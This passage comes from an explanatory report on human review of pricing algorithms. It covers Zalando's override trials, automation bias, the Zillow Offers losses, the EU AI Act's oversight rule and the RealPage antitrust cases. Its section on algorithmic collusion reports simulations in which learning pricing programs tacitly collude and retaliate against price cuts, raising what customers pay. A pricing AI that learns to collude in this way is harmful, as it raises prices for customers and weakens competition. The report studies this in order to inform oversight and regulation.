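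If the software charges £100 for a coat every week and always sells about 65, its sales data give very little indication of how many would sell at £80. A manager who cuts the price to £80 and sells 90 adds a second point from which to estimate demand. Her price may earn less that week and still be worthwhile, because the software can use the result to set better prices for the rest of the season.

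Overrides can also distort the software's estimates of demand, even when the manager's decision is good. Suppose the manager raises the price to £120 in the week of the magazine feature and still sells 65 coats. If the software has no data on the feature, it may estimate that an extra £20 doesn't reduce sales. When it then charges £120 in an ordinary week, only 40 coats sell, bringing in £4,800 instead of £6,500.

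Chen and colleagues find that combining people and software can beat either alone if people's judgment differs enough from the algorithm's to improve its learning, but isn't biased enough to cancel that benefit. Early overrides help mainly by giving the algorithm information, and later ones mainly by correcting its errors. A company might therefore give managers more freedom with a new product than with one that has been on sale for months. This agrees with the car-parts experiments, in which buyers did best with new products, though probably because they knew things the software didn't.

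CRA's summary doesn't give the size of these effects at any company, but Zalando does have the underlying problem. Gouttes explains that Zalando never discounts its bestsellers deeply but gives poor sellers very deep discounts, so its forecasting models have no data on deeply discounted bestsellers. Zalando's remedies include banning certain discounts, testing some decisions before using them widely, and developing models meant to separate the effect of a discount from the reasons for it. Varying prices at random, as the Asia-Pacific airline did with its seat fees, is a more reliable way to gather information than waiting for managers to disagree with the software.

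Zalando's two trials couldn't measure any of this. Blocking overrides for two weeks hardly changes the sales history from which the software learns.

### Which overrides to keep

Only the Zalando trials tested overrides directly, by comparing similar products with and without them. The other studies measured recommendations, willingness to accept them, or the likely effect of removing people altogether.

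| Study | Set-up | Who could override | Outcome | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zalando, first trial | Algorithm's discount applies by default | Category managers, with deeper discounts only | Blocking low-rated overrides raised profit | Randomised, 15 days |
| Zalando, second trial | The same | The same | Blocking all overrides had no significant effect on profit; blocking the top-rated half reduced it | Randomised, 13 days |
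| Hotels | Old price stays until someone acts | Hotel managers | Automation would reduce losses from wrong prices by 4% to 36% | Records from nine hotels, with a model |
| Metals seller | Software recommends a price for each quote | Salespeople | Recommendations raised profit per line by 11% | Randomised, eight working days |
| Zara | Software recommends clearance prices | Country managers | Clearer information raised franchise managers' acceptance by 9.5 points | Records from seven campaigns |

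Huelden and colleagues believe Zalando's software can identify good overrides because guardrails sometimes prevent it from setting the discount it calculates to be best. In the earlier example of a €100 coat, the software predicted the most profit at 20% off, but a guardrail limited the first week's discount to 10%. A manager who goes straight to 20% is overruling only the guardrail, since the forecast also favors that discount. If she instead chooses 60% off and the forecast predicts a loss, she is relying entirely on her own judgment.

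The researchers haven't tested this explanation. If it is correct, overrides help partly because the guardrails are too tight, and the company could get some of that benefit by relaxing them for products with reliable forecasts. It would still want a person to review the largest cuts.

Screening overrides by predicted quality would cost Zalando little because it already has the software. By the second trial's estimates, keeping the half of overrides with the highest predicted quality and blocking the rest would raise profit on the overridden items by about 5%. Those items bring in 7% of the company's profit, so the total gain would be about a third of 1%. The result behind this estimate could also be due to chance. Screening would matter more at a company whose managers override half of all prices.

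A serious weakness of the screen is that it can also block good overrides. If a category manager knows that a colour is going out of fashion, the software will still predict healthy sales at the current price and give her deep discount a low rating. The screen would then block a decision based on private information, which is the reason to have her review prices. In the first trial, such cases were either too rare to outweigh the bad overrides or too slow to show a benefit within 15 days.

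The metals study suggests instead that a company decide who should set a price before anyone sets it. This saves salespeople the time they would spend on routine orders, whereas with a screen they still do the work and some of it is discarded. But if people received only complex orders, they would not price a simple order from a customer who had just mentioned an emergency on the phone. To avoid this, a company could let salespeople claim a routine order if they give a reason.

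Zalando has also moved some human control away from individual prices. In the newer design that Gouttes describes, a pricing manager chooses a single number for each country that sets how much long-term profit the software gives up for immediate revenue. She can change it quickly if a competitor starts an aggressive campaign, without revising thousands of discounts. Because the number is hard to interpret on its own, the software shows her the expected financial result of each setting. But a mistake with this number affects a whole country, and a manager can't use it to mark down one unfashionable colour.

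Whichever method a company chooses, it can keep testing that method with a small permanent trial. It could let through a random 5% of the overrides that its screen rejects, block a random 5% of those it accepts, and track the products until the end of the season. Some of those prices would lose money, but the company would find out whether its managers were right about the unfashionable colour, after counting the cost of the coats left in the warehouse.

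## Can reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Zalando's trials measured whether managers' overrides raised profit on average. Many companies instead keep people in charge to stop the rare mistake that would cost far more than an ordinary bad price. A reviewer can be good at raising average profit but poor at catching these rare mistakes, or the reverse.

In a hypothetical case, software makes 1,000 decisions, of which 999 are good and one would cost $100,000. A reviewer has an even chance of catching the bad one, but she also spoils 50 good decisions at a cost of $500 each. On average she saves $50,000 and loses $25,000, so she is worth having even though the share of good decisions falls from 99.9% to about 95%, which the usual measures would count as a worse result. If the serious error occurred only once in 10,000 decisions and she spoiled good ones at the same rate, she would lose five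 times what she saved.

To catch such an error, a reviewer needs:

- a visible sign that something is wrong;
- time to look into it before the damage is done;
- the skill to tell an error from an unusual but correct decision;
- the authority to stop it;
- an incentive to object, or at least no penalty for doing so.

Anyone can see that a coat priced at €8 should probably cost €80. But if someone has entered the stock as 4,000 coats instead of 400, the software may choose a 40% discount that looks ordinary. Only a manager who knows the real stock would question it, and she may be reluctant to if her bonus depends on the number of coats sold.

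### Ten seconds per product

An average category at Zalando contains about 39,000 products. Checking each for ten seconds would take 108 hours, or nearly three working weeks, but category managers usually review prices once a week. Checking every product separately in all 25 countries would take about 2,700 hours, more than a working year. Ten seconds is enough to notice a coat at €8, but not to find out why a discount has gone from 20% to 40%. Zalando's pricing managers approve whole batches, probably because checking each price would take too long.

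The manager can save time by checking a random sample. If 39 of the 39,000 prices are seriously wrong, a sample of 300 takes 50 minutes to check and has only a 26% chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance, she would have to check about 2,900 products. That would take a full day, and on average she would find three of the 39. Sampling is much better at measuring common faults. If 5% of prices were wrong, the same 300 products would include about 15 of them. A single error can also lead her to others with the same cause, such as every product whose stock figure came from one faulty file.

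Alerts compare results with what the company expected. A coat mistakenly priced at €8 sells out within hours and sets off an alert, but one priced far too high sells slowly, just as an unpopular coat would. Alerts also arrive after the damage has started, and staff who receive mostly false ones may stop responding, as maintenance technicians sometimes do.

Review by exception, in which people see only the cases that the software passes on, misses mistakes that the software makes with high confidence and within its limits. With a 15% limit on weekly cuts, a faulty forecast could lower a coat's price from £120 to £102, £87, £74 and then £63, nearly halving it in four weeks without breaking the rule. A second limit on the total cut in a month would catch this, but only if someone thought to set one. It is therefore worth also checking a small random sample, which can reveal errors that nobody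 wrote a rule for.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to accept a wrong price because the software proposed it, or to overlook a problem because the software raised no alert. Both mistakes are more likely when the software is usually right. If one price in 1,000 is seriously wrong, a manager who checks 300 a day sees an error about every three days, and Bainbridge's evidence on watching automatic systems suggests that her attention will lapse long before then.

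How well people resist a wrong answer depends heavily on how good they are at the task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI for several tasks, two of which had opposite results.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
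| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% correct | 81% | 90% |

On 100 hotel reviews, the AI made 27 mistakes and people working with it made 31, so they changed four more right answers to wrong than wrong answers to right. With the birds, they corrected 17 more answers than they got wrong by overruling the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to ignore it, though the experiment did not test this directly.

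The same pattern appears across the whole meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations, equivalent to 2.3 points on a test where scores typically vary by ten points around their average. The combination did better than people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations.

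When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is close to recommendation mode. Showing people an explanation or the AI's level of confidence made no significant difference.

Most of these experiments used AI that is now out of date. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers and almost no overlap with the earlier studies, and found similar results. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 results allowed the second comparison, because most researchers had not tested the AI by itself.

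Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task than when both worked on all of it. This fits the metals seller's simulation, in which a program decided whether the salesperson or the model should price each order. Gains over people working alone were also larger when explanations were provided, unlike in the earlier analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these differences as ideas to test in future experiments, because studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

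The newer analysis itself used machine-led execution. AI agents screened 15,495 records, chose the papers and extracted the figures, while the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. Even if a sample had contained no errors, the true error rate at that stage could have been almost 10%. The researchers call their checks small and warn that the second AI system they used as an auditor may make the same kinds of mistakes as the first.

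Both analyses measure average performance, so neither shows how often reviewers prevent a disaster. A reviewer who lowers average performance may still be worth having if they sometimes prevent a large loss, like the one who saved $50,000 in the first example. But people seem to be bad at spotting errors that take judgment to recognise when the software is better than they are. An error like the €8 coat is easier to catch, because even a manager who is much worse than the software at setting prices can see that the price is absurd.

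### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes in 2018 to repair and resell them within a few months. It wanted the service, Zillow Offers, to make money from fees rather than rising prices. In its November 2021 earnings call, Zillow (2021) said it had aimed to stay within 2% of break-even, which required forecasting home prices three to six months ahead.

Much of the public information about Zillow's internal pricing comes from investors who sued the company, relying on press reports and former employees. They have not yet proved their case, and Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2026) lists a trial date in September 2027.

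According to the investors, each offer began with the Zestimate, Zillow's automated estimate of a home's value. Pricing staff adjusted it, and other models estimated how long the home would take to sell and how much its value would change in the meantime. If the owner was interested, an inspector visited and Zillow subtracted the cost of repairs before making a final offer. People therefore had two chances to correct the software, during the pricing review and during the inspection. From February 2021, Zillow also used the Zestimate itself as the first cash offer for some homes.

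In the first quarter of 2021, home prices were rising faster than Zillow's models predicted. Zillow made about 5.5% on each home, well outside its 2% limit, and fell behind its purchase target. The breach correctly signaled that its offers were too low.

Zillow's management raised the offers its algorithm recommended. Midpage's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc* (2022), a summary of a court ruling, describes additions called overlays that reportedly put offers 4% to 8% above the recommendations. The homes Zillow sold that summer brought in about $387,000 each, and at that price the overlays would add between $15,000 and $31,000.

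One former Zillow pricing analyst said he could change other figures in his spreadsheet but not the amount added to his valuation. He recalled valuing a home at $800,000 and then seeing another $75,000 added. He and his colleagues complained, but the machine-learning team insisted that the additions were right. When he later reviewed houses that had failed to sell, he always concluded that they would have sold at his own price. Zillow judged him partly on the accuracy of his valuations, so he had a reason to blame the additions, but also a strong reason to notice them.

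Zillow bought 1,856 homes in the first quarter, 3,805 in the second and 9,680 in the third, when it sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). Its third-quarter purchases averaged about 105 homes a day. If staff had waited 60 days before asking why a house had not sold, Zillow would have bought another 6,300 at that rate, so even an analyst with full authority would have received much of the evidence too late.

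In October 2021, Zillow stopped signing new contracts to buy homes and blamed a shortage of workers to repair them. Two weeks later it said it was closing the business because it could not forecast prices accurately enough, according to Fortune (2021). It then owned about 9,800 homes. Zillow (2021) reduced their value by $304 million, or about $31,000 each. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mainly on homes it had yet to buy, most of them already under contract. Nearly half of these losses were therefore still to come when it stopped making offers.

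Zillow reported that its division that bought and sold homes lost $881 million before tax in 2021, a figure that includes ordinary running costs as well as losses from bad purchases. The Real Deal (2022) puts the average loss at about $25,000 per home sold, before interest, and reports that Zillow cut 2,000 jobs, a quarter of its staff.

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the forecasts. "Our observed error rate has been far more volatile than we thought possible," he said (Inman, 2021). Zillow had made 5.76% on each home in the second quarter and expected to lose 5% to 7% in the fourth. Barton would not treat the pandemic housing market as a one-off. He expected other shocks and thought that expanding the business could put the whole company at risk.

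| Disputed question | Zillow's account | The investors' account |
|---|---|---|
| Why did it pay too much? | Prices moved by more than its models had allowed for | Managers raised offers above the models' prices to buy more homes |
| Why did resales take so long? | Labour was scarce, and Zillow overestimated how fast it could expand | Zillow cut what it paid contractors, who then turned down work |
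| Did it mislead investors? | Its warnings about risk were adequate | It credited better algorithms for growth that came from the overlays |

According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the court dismissed one allegation in December 2022 and let the rest proceed. At that stage, a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would support a legal claim.

The size of the overlays fits the investors' account. A 7% addition on a $387,000 home is about $27,000, close to the average loss. This doesn't prove the account, because homes also cost money to repair, hold and sell, and lower offers would have brought in fewer and different homes. Zillow's account also has some support, since its models had been badly wrong in the other direction a few months earlier. Both accounts could be partly right if managers overcorrected a real error just as price growth was slowing.

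It is unclear whether the overlays were a human override. A former data scientist described them as separate from the algorithm, and when he asked about them, he was told the company had a greater appetite for risk. The pricing analyst thought they reflected the machine-learning team's view of prices 60 to 90 days ahead, but could give no specific basis for this.

If the former employees are right, some Zillow staff had the skill to see the problem and a reason to object, but they lacked authority, and the managers who had it wanted to buy more homes. Better training against automation bias would not have changed that.

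### An error that people stopped

Cases where a reviewer prevented a serious mistake are harder to document, partly because a company has little to report when someone stops a bad price. The best example in these three fields is probably from the USS Mason, whose crew chose not to act on faulty maintenance alerts.

The crew could stop an error more easily than Zillow's analysts could, because an alert had no effect until the crew acted on it. The analysts would have had to get a fixed addition removed.

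### The cost and speed of checking

Finance teams seem to spend a lot of time checking AI. Bacudo (2026), in *CFOs spend 26% of time checking AI outputs, survey finds*, reports on a survey commissioned by Datarails, which sells finance software. It covered 270 finance leaders at American companies with more than 1,000 employees. In July 2026, they said their teams spent an average of 26% of the working day, or just over two hours out of eight, verifying or correcting AI output. For 8% of them, this work took more than half the day. At ten seconds per check and two hours a day, one person would need more than ten weeks to check one average Zalando category.

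These are leaders' estimates rather than timed records, and Datarails benefits if companies believe that other AI tools need a lot of checking. The published results don't include the number of errors the checks found or the amount of work the AI saved. If a team spends 26% of its day on checking, AI frees time only if it saves more than that elsewhere.

Other answers suggest which mistakes are hardest to catch. The most common frustration, which 65% named, was a confident answer based on the wrong data. Review by exception would tend to miss this kind of error, because software is unlikely to refer a case to a person when its confidence is high. Another 56% said that colleagues had received materially different answers from the same prompt and data. This inconsistency gives reviewers an easy check. If they run the same question twice and get two different revenue figures, at least one is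 wrong.

Only 5% of these leaders trusted AI to produce a financial report for the board without human review, and 4% trusted it to close the monthly accounts without oversight. Three-quarters said they were cautious mainly because they couldn't audit how the AI had reached its results.

Finding an error is of limited use if the company can't stop the system quickly. Deloitte found that most organisations would need several business days or longer to pause AI use, which is worrying. That finding concerns overspending rather than wrong decisions, and a company can probably switch off one pricing program faster than all its AI tools. But delays are expensive when software makes many decisions. At the rate Zillow was buying in the third quarter of 2021, one more week meant about 740 more homes, which would lose about $18 million at an average loss of $25,000 each.

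### The EU's rule on human oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are running. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, a company that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

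On paper, the Act covers most of what a reviewer needs. But it doesn't limit how many decisions one person may oversee or address bonuses that discourage reviewers from objecting. Green's criticism that policies often require oversight people can't reliably provide therefore still applies.

The Act became law in 2024, and its rules for the high-risk uses it lists were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay. The European Parliament and the member states' governments backed December 2027 for those uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

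Few of the business uses described so far come under Article 14. The list of high-risk uses leaves out revenue forecasting and the pricing of clothes, hotel rooms and airline seats. It includes software that assesses a person's creditworthiness, or that assesses risk and sets prices for an individual's life or health insurance. Predictive maintenance counts only where the software is a safety component, for example in running a water, gas or electricity supply, so a program that schedules new bearings for a clothing factory would normally not count. Aircraft and trains come mainly under their own safety laws. Article 14 would not have covered Zillow's offers even if the company had bought homes in Europe.

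## Does company review protect customers and competition?

Company review may not protect customers from prices that raise profit at their expense. If pricing software raises a coat from £100 to £120 because customers will pay it, a manager whose bonus depends on profit has a strong incentive to approve the increase. Correcting a pricing error protects the company but doesn't always help customers. If the software prices an £80 coat at £8, a manager who corrects the price saves the company money, but customers would have been better off with the error. If the software prices the same coat at £800, the correction helps both, because nobody would have bought it at that price.

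Companies usually judge review by forecast errors and profit, so this would not count as a failure. At Zalando, the low-rated overrides that reduced the company's profit also gave customers lower prices. Better oversight of pricing software can therefore leave customers worse off.

High prices are usually legal, and a shop with many competitors can't sustain them for long. The more serious worry is that pricing software could weaken the competition that normally keeps prices down.

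### Two sellers and no agreement

Suppose two shops sell the same umbrella, and 60 customers a week each want to buy one. To keep the sums simple, the umbrellas cost the shops nothing. Customers buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly between the two if the prices match, and they won't pay more than £4. If both shops charge £4, each sells 30 umbrellas and earns £120. If one cuts its price to £3, it sells all 60 and earns £180, while the other earns nothing.

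Now suppose the second shop's software charges £4 as long as the first shop does, drops to £1 for a week after being undercut, and then returns to £4.

| First shop's plan | Week 1 | Week 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep charging £4 | £120 | £120 | £240 |
| Cut to £3, then match the rival at £1 | £180 | £30 | £210 |

Undercutting now loses money, so both shops stay at £4. If the first shop values a pound next week at δ pounds today, it does better by staying at £4 whenever

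120 + 120δ ≥ 180 + 30δ,

which is true if δ is at least two-thirds. Customers pay £240 a week in total, compared with £60 if both shops charged £1.

A shop gains more from undercutting when its rival is slow to respond. If the second shop took three weeks to react, the first would earn £570 over four weeks by undercutting, compared with £480 by staying at £4. Software that checks rivals' prices every hour removes most of the reward for cutting first.

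Economists call this tacit collusion. The two managers would have broken competition law almost anywhere if they had agreed to charge £4, but they generally do not break it if each works out independently that a price cut would be unprofitable. A careful reviewer at either shop would reach the same conclusion as the software and approve £4.

### Can software learn this by itself?

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated a market in which each firm set prices using Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different prices, records the resulting profits and gradually favours the prices that earned most. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate. Each chose from 15 prices and remembered only the previous round's prices.

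The researchers ran each set-up 1,000 times. With two firms, profits typically ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The figure fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. The programs had also learned something close to the umbrella shop's rule. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then raised their prices back up over several rounds.

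The software took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. A shop that changed its price once a day would need more than a thousand years to get through half a million rounds. A company could train its software in a simulated market first, but the result would depend on how well the simulation matched the real market and on what software its rivals used.

Assad, Clark and colleagues looked for the effect among German petrol stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). German stations must report price changes to the authorities, so the data are unusually complete, but they don't show which stations use pricing software. The researchers inferred this from sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to rivals. Stations that adopt software may differ from those that don't, so the researchers also used adoption across each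 station's brand, which depends more on head office decisions than on local conditions.

In the 2020 working paper, margins rose by about 9% at adopting stations that had local competitors, but not at those without any. In markets with exactly two stations, margins rose by 28% when both adopted the software and hardly changed when only one did. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, 28% is about 2 cents, or just over a euro on a 50-litre tank.

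Better forecasting alone does not easily explain this pattern, because it should also raise profits at stations without competitors. Margins also began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which would fit software that slowly learned not to undercut. But the researchers did not see the software itself or know how often station staff overruled it.

### When people can overrule a colluding algorithm

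In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) studied pricing with people involved in the decisions. They recruited 300 participants for a laboratory market with the same numbers as the umbrella example. In each round, pairs of sellers chose whole-number prices from 0 to 5, and the game then had a 95% chance of continuing. Participants played five games, changing opponents between games.

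A third of the participants set every price themselves. Another third could let an algorithm set all their prices for a whole game. The rest could ask the algorithm for advice, which appeared as a pre-filled price they could change. The algorithm had already learned to collude in simulations. It started at 4, so two copies of it would charge 4 forever. If the other seller undercut it, it dropped to 1 and went back to 4 only after both sellers had charged 1 in the same round.

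Between 45% and 86% of participants used the algorithm, depending on the game and on whether they could override it. On average, 53% used it when they had to give up control and 82% when they could override it. In both groups, fewer participants used it as they gained experience.

Normann and colleagues expected the algorithm to raise prices. In the first game, the option of full delegation raised the average market price from about 2.5 to 3.2. By the fifth game, the average price was highest, at 3.1, where participants set their own prices, compared with 2.7 where they could delegate and 2.2 where they could get advice.

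Full delegation kept prices high only when both sellers chose it, which about a quarter of pairs did after the first game. When one seller delegated and the other didn't, the human often exploited the algorithm by charging 3 while it charged 4, then 1 while it retaliated, and repeating the cycle. The human earned an average of 105 a round this way, less than the 120 from steadily charging 4, and the delegating seller earned 15. Participants had practised against the algorithm and knew how it behaved, so the researchers think many of them cared more about beating the other seller than about their own earnings.

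Advice, by contrast, failed because participants often didn't follow it. When the algorithm recommended a price of 4, they charged it between 50% and 79% of the time, depending on the game, and mostly charged less when they didn't. When it recommended 1, between 32% and 43% charged more. Some may have wanted to get back to high prices, but raising the price too early delayed that, because the algorithm kept recommending 1 until both sellers had charged it.

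Buyers therefore benefited from the sellers' spite and impatience. The sellers weren't trying to protect them, and a company would see the same behaviour as a fault to correct through training, bonuses or fewer chances to override. The experiment also doesn't support going back to human pricing, because the sellers who had no algorithm learned to keep prices high, and by the last game their buyers paid the most.

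Real pricing managers have more at stake than the participants, who earned an average of €18.61, and they usually face more than one competitor. But the results from pairs in which both participants delegated match those from the German petrol stations, where margins rose only if both rivals used software. Together, these findings suggest that customers are most at risk when all the main sellers automate and their staff stop intervening.

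### RealPage and the right to say no

The best-known American case concerns RealPage, a Texas company that sells software that recommends apartment rents. The US government sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large landlords as defendants in January 2025. Landlords' staff had the right to override the recommendations, and the dispute was largely about how freely they could use it.

The government alleged that RealPage's software used confidential data from competing landlords, including new leases and expected occupancy, to recommend rents to each of them. Landlords could refuse a recommendation, but according to the complaint, RealPage made it easier to accept than to decline and pushed clients to adopt "auto-accept" settings, which put recommended rents into effect without individual approval. The Justice Department also said RealPage used its pricing advisers to encourage loyalty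 to the recommendations. In the complaint, it called these advisers a "check and balance" on property managers, so by this account the advisers were checking the human reviewers instead of the software.

Auto-accept makes execution machine-led by applying recommendations automatically, with set limits as guardrails. In its case against the landlords, the Justice Department alleged that one of them, Greystar, gave a competitor its standard auto-accept settings, including the daily and weekly limits. Sharing such limits can help competitors align their prices.

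RealPage denied pressuring anyone. RealPage (2024) said that customers "always have 100% discretion" over recommendations, never suffer for declining them, and accept far fewer than its critics alleged. RealPage's *Revenue Management FAQs* (2022) had described following 80% to 95% of recommendations as "common and expected" for landlords, and warned that following all of them might be a sign of poor use. The FAQs also gave an example of discretion that helped tenants, in which many apartment operators chose to cap rents after Hurricane Harvey left many Houston households without homes in 2017.

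The share of recommendations that managers accept neither proves nor rules out collusion. The busy hotel managers in Garcia and colleagues' study copied most recommendations, largely to save effort. A recommendation can also raise a price when a manager overrides it. Suppose a property manager would have charged $2,000 a month, the software recommends $2,200, and she chooses $2,100. The records show an independent decision, but the tenant pays $100 more than if the manager had never seen the recommendation. The government alleged that RealPage's recommendations raised market rents even when landlords did not accept them, and the American Antitrust Institute asked in its *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) how limits on the software's features would prevent that.

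### What the RealPage settlement changed

RealPage and the government announced a settlement in November 2025. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains its terms.

| Subject | What the government alleged | What the settlement requires |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals' data | The software recommended rents using competitors' confidential data | With narrow exceptions, it may use only the owner's own or public data when recommending a rent |
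| Training | RealPage trained its models on such data | Training data must be at least 12 months old and must not come from active leases |
| Auto-accept | RealPage pushed landlords to use it | Each landlord must set its own limits |
| Overrides | Declining a recommendation took more time and effort | RealPage may not obstruct overrides, or require or reward acceptance |
| Price limits | Recommendations could go above a ceiling but not below a floor | Both limits must allow the same percentage of movement, which the landlord chooses |

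The rule on price limits corrects a guardrail that favoured landlords. Suppose competitors' rents put the floor at $1,800 and the ceiling at $2,200. If demand fell and the model calculated a rent of $1,700, the software would still recommend $1,800, but if demand rose and the model calculated $2,300, the software could recommend the full $2,300. Under the settlement, a landlord that lets recommendations go 5% above the ceiling, to $2,310, must also let them fall 5% below the floor, to $1,710. RealPage can no longer use competitors' confidential data to set the floor and ceiling.

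The data rule has an exception for owners who lack two years of comparable records for a property. RealPage may supplement their records with another owner's data, but only from a different metropolitan area, and it may not use the same data for competing owners in one area.

The override rules give landlords more control over the software, though a landlord may use that control to charge tenants as much as it can. The data rules protect tenants more because they limit the information about competitors that the software can use. Under the settlement, government lawyers can also inspect RealPage's code, and an outside monitor will check compliance for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18 months. A landlord's own reviewer could not make these checks because she sees only her employer's recommendations.

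A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). It lasts seven years, but the government can end it after four. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and, according to Rico (2025), paid no damages. North Carolina's attorney general confirmed to WSOC-TV that the state's own case was continuing. RealPage argues that its federal settlement leaves the states with nothing to sue over, but the states disagree, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

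Tenants brought a separate class action against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that a federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements in that case. The settlement fund totals $359,925,000, according to the official website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The settlements cover people who rented in properties licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The settling defendants deny the allegations.

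Because these cases ended in settlements, no court decided whether the software raised rents, or by how much. RealPage's chief executive, Wakeham, told Real Estate News (2026) that rents were high because demand for apartments exceeded supply. A housing shortage and collusion can both raise rents in the same city, so evidence of one doesn't rule out the other.

### Hotels and the cost of overriding

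American appeals courts have considered the same question in two cases about casino hotels that used pricing software from Cendyn. *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, compares the cases.

In the Las Vegas case, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the customers' claims in 2025. By then the customers had dropped the argument that the hotels conspired with each other. They argued only that the hotels' separate licences for the same software together harmed competition. They did not allege that the software shared one hotel's confidential data with another, or that hotels had to accept its prices. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026.

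In the Atlantic City case, a lower court also dismissed the claims, partly because each hotel had the final say over its prices and the hotels had adopted the software at different times over 14 years. The Third Circuit revived the case on July 29, 2026. The customers alleged that the software used every hotel's current, confidential prices and occupancy to recommend rates to the others, and that the hotels accepted about 90% of the recommendations. They also alleged that a hotel could override a rate only in "need and extreme circumstances" and received a score for how often it did so.

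The court held that a right to override does not defeat the claim if these allegations are true. It made no finding about how the software works, so the customers still have to prove what they allege. It also noted that using an algorithm to compete is not wrong in itself.

Lawyers disagree about whether the two rulings conflict. Arnold & Porter considers them largely compatible because the customers alleged different facts. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels*, see a potential conflict that the Supreme Court might have to settle. Arnold & Porter's reading seems stronger, since the Ninth Circuit had said that its analysis might change if the software shared confidential information.

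The Third Circuit treated discretion much as Aghion and Tirole would, by looking past the formal right to decide. Recording and questioning every override helps a company with good software learn which overrides lose money. Under that approach, however, the same practice could become evidence that the company gave up independent pricing if its competitors use the same software, especially if the vendor tracks the overrides.

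### State laws on pricing algorithms

Some states no longer rely only on older laws against conspiracies. A New York law that took effect in December 2025 bars residential landlords from setting rents with software that combines data from several owners and recommends prices. The ban applies even if the landlord can reject the recommendation.

California's law, Assembly Bill 325, took effect in January 2026 and covers all industries. It prohibits using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also bans coercing another business into adopting the algorithm's recommended price, which is the kind of pressure the government alleged against RealPage. The law also makes it harder for defendants to get a lawsuit dismissed early.

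These laws don't cover everything that Calvano and colleagues simulated. Their programs shared no confidential data, had no common supplier and coerced nobody. If two shops buy different software and each program learns that undercutting the other lowers profit, New York's rental law would not apply, and a plaintiff using California's law would still have to identify a shared algorithm. A regulator could test the software by feeding it a rival's price cut and seeing how it responds, but matching a competitor's low price could be a sign of either collusion or competition.

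### Personalised fares

Personalised pricing can harm customers even when companies don't coordinate, and it is hard for a reviewer to detect. A $300 fare looks reasonable to her, and she can't tell that it is unfair, or even personalised, unless she knows what the airline offered someone else for the same seat at the same moment.

The dispute over Delta's pricing software is partly about what counts as personal data. Writing in August 2026, Leff believes Delta's denial that it used such data was accurate at that point, but he calls the company's answer to Congress misleading because it left out where Delta was heading. In 2024, Delta had told investors about an offer available at a given moment to "you, the individual". Its denial concerned what the software was doing at the time, so Delta could still have been planning to do more later.

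An airline also doesn't need a passenger's name to estimate what she will pay. Leff lists other signals, including her device, her loyalty status, her other searches in the same session and whether she arrived through a company's travel website. An airline can infer a good deal from a search for a flight tomorrow morning, but airlines have charged more for late bookings for decades. Her loyalty status is closer to personal data. A ban that covers only names and purchase histories would leave most of these methods legal, but a ban that covers any sign of willingness to pay could prohibit ordinary advance-purchase discounts.

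Airlines for America, whose members include Delta, American and United, has endorsed a ban on surveillance pricing without settling what it should cover. *Airline Lobby Backs Ban on Surveillance Pricing* (Maharishi, 2026) reports that the group's chief executive, Chris Sununu, told a congressional hearing in June that he supported a ban "100%" and that no member airline engaged in the practice. Fetcherr, which supplies Delta's software, also denies using personal data. If these denials are accurate, a narrow ban would not require the airlines to change their current pricing, though it could still stop them from adopting the practice later.

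In January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer regulator, published early findings on tools that could use a shopper's location, browsing history and even mouse movements to adjust prices. Leff reports that the FTC has since warned retailers about using private data to raise prices. But its authority over unfair practices doesn't extend to airlines, which come under the Department of Transportation. When that department considered personalised offers in 2014, it did not treat them as illegal in themselves, but it left open whether pricing by income, marital status or the purpose of a trip would be unfair.

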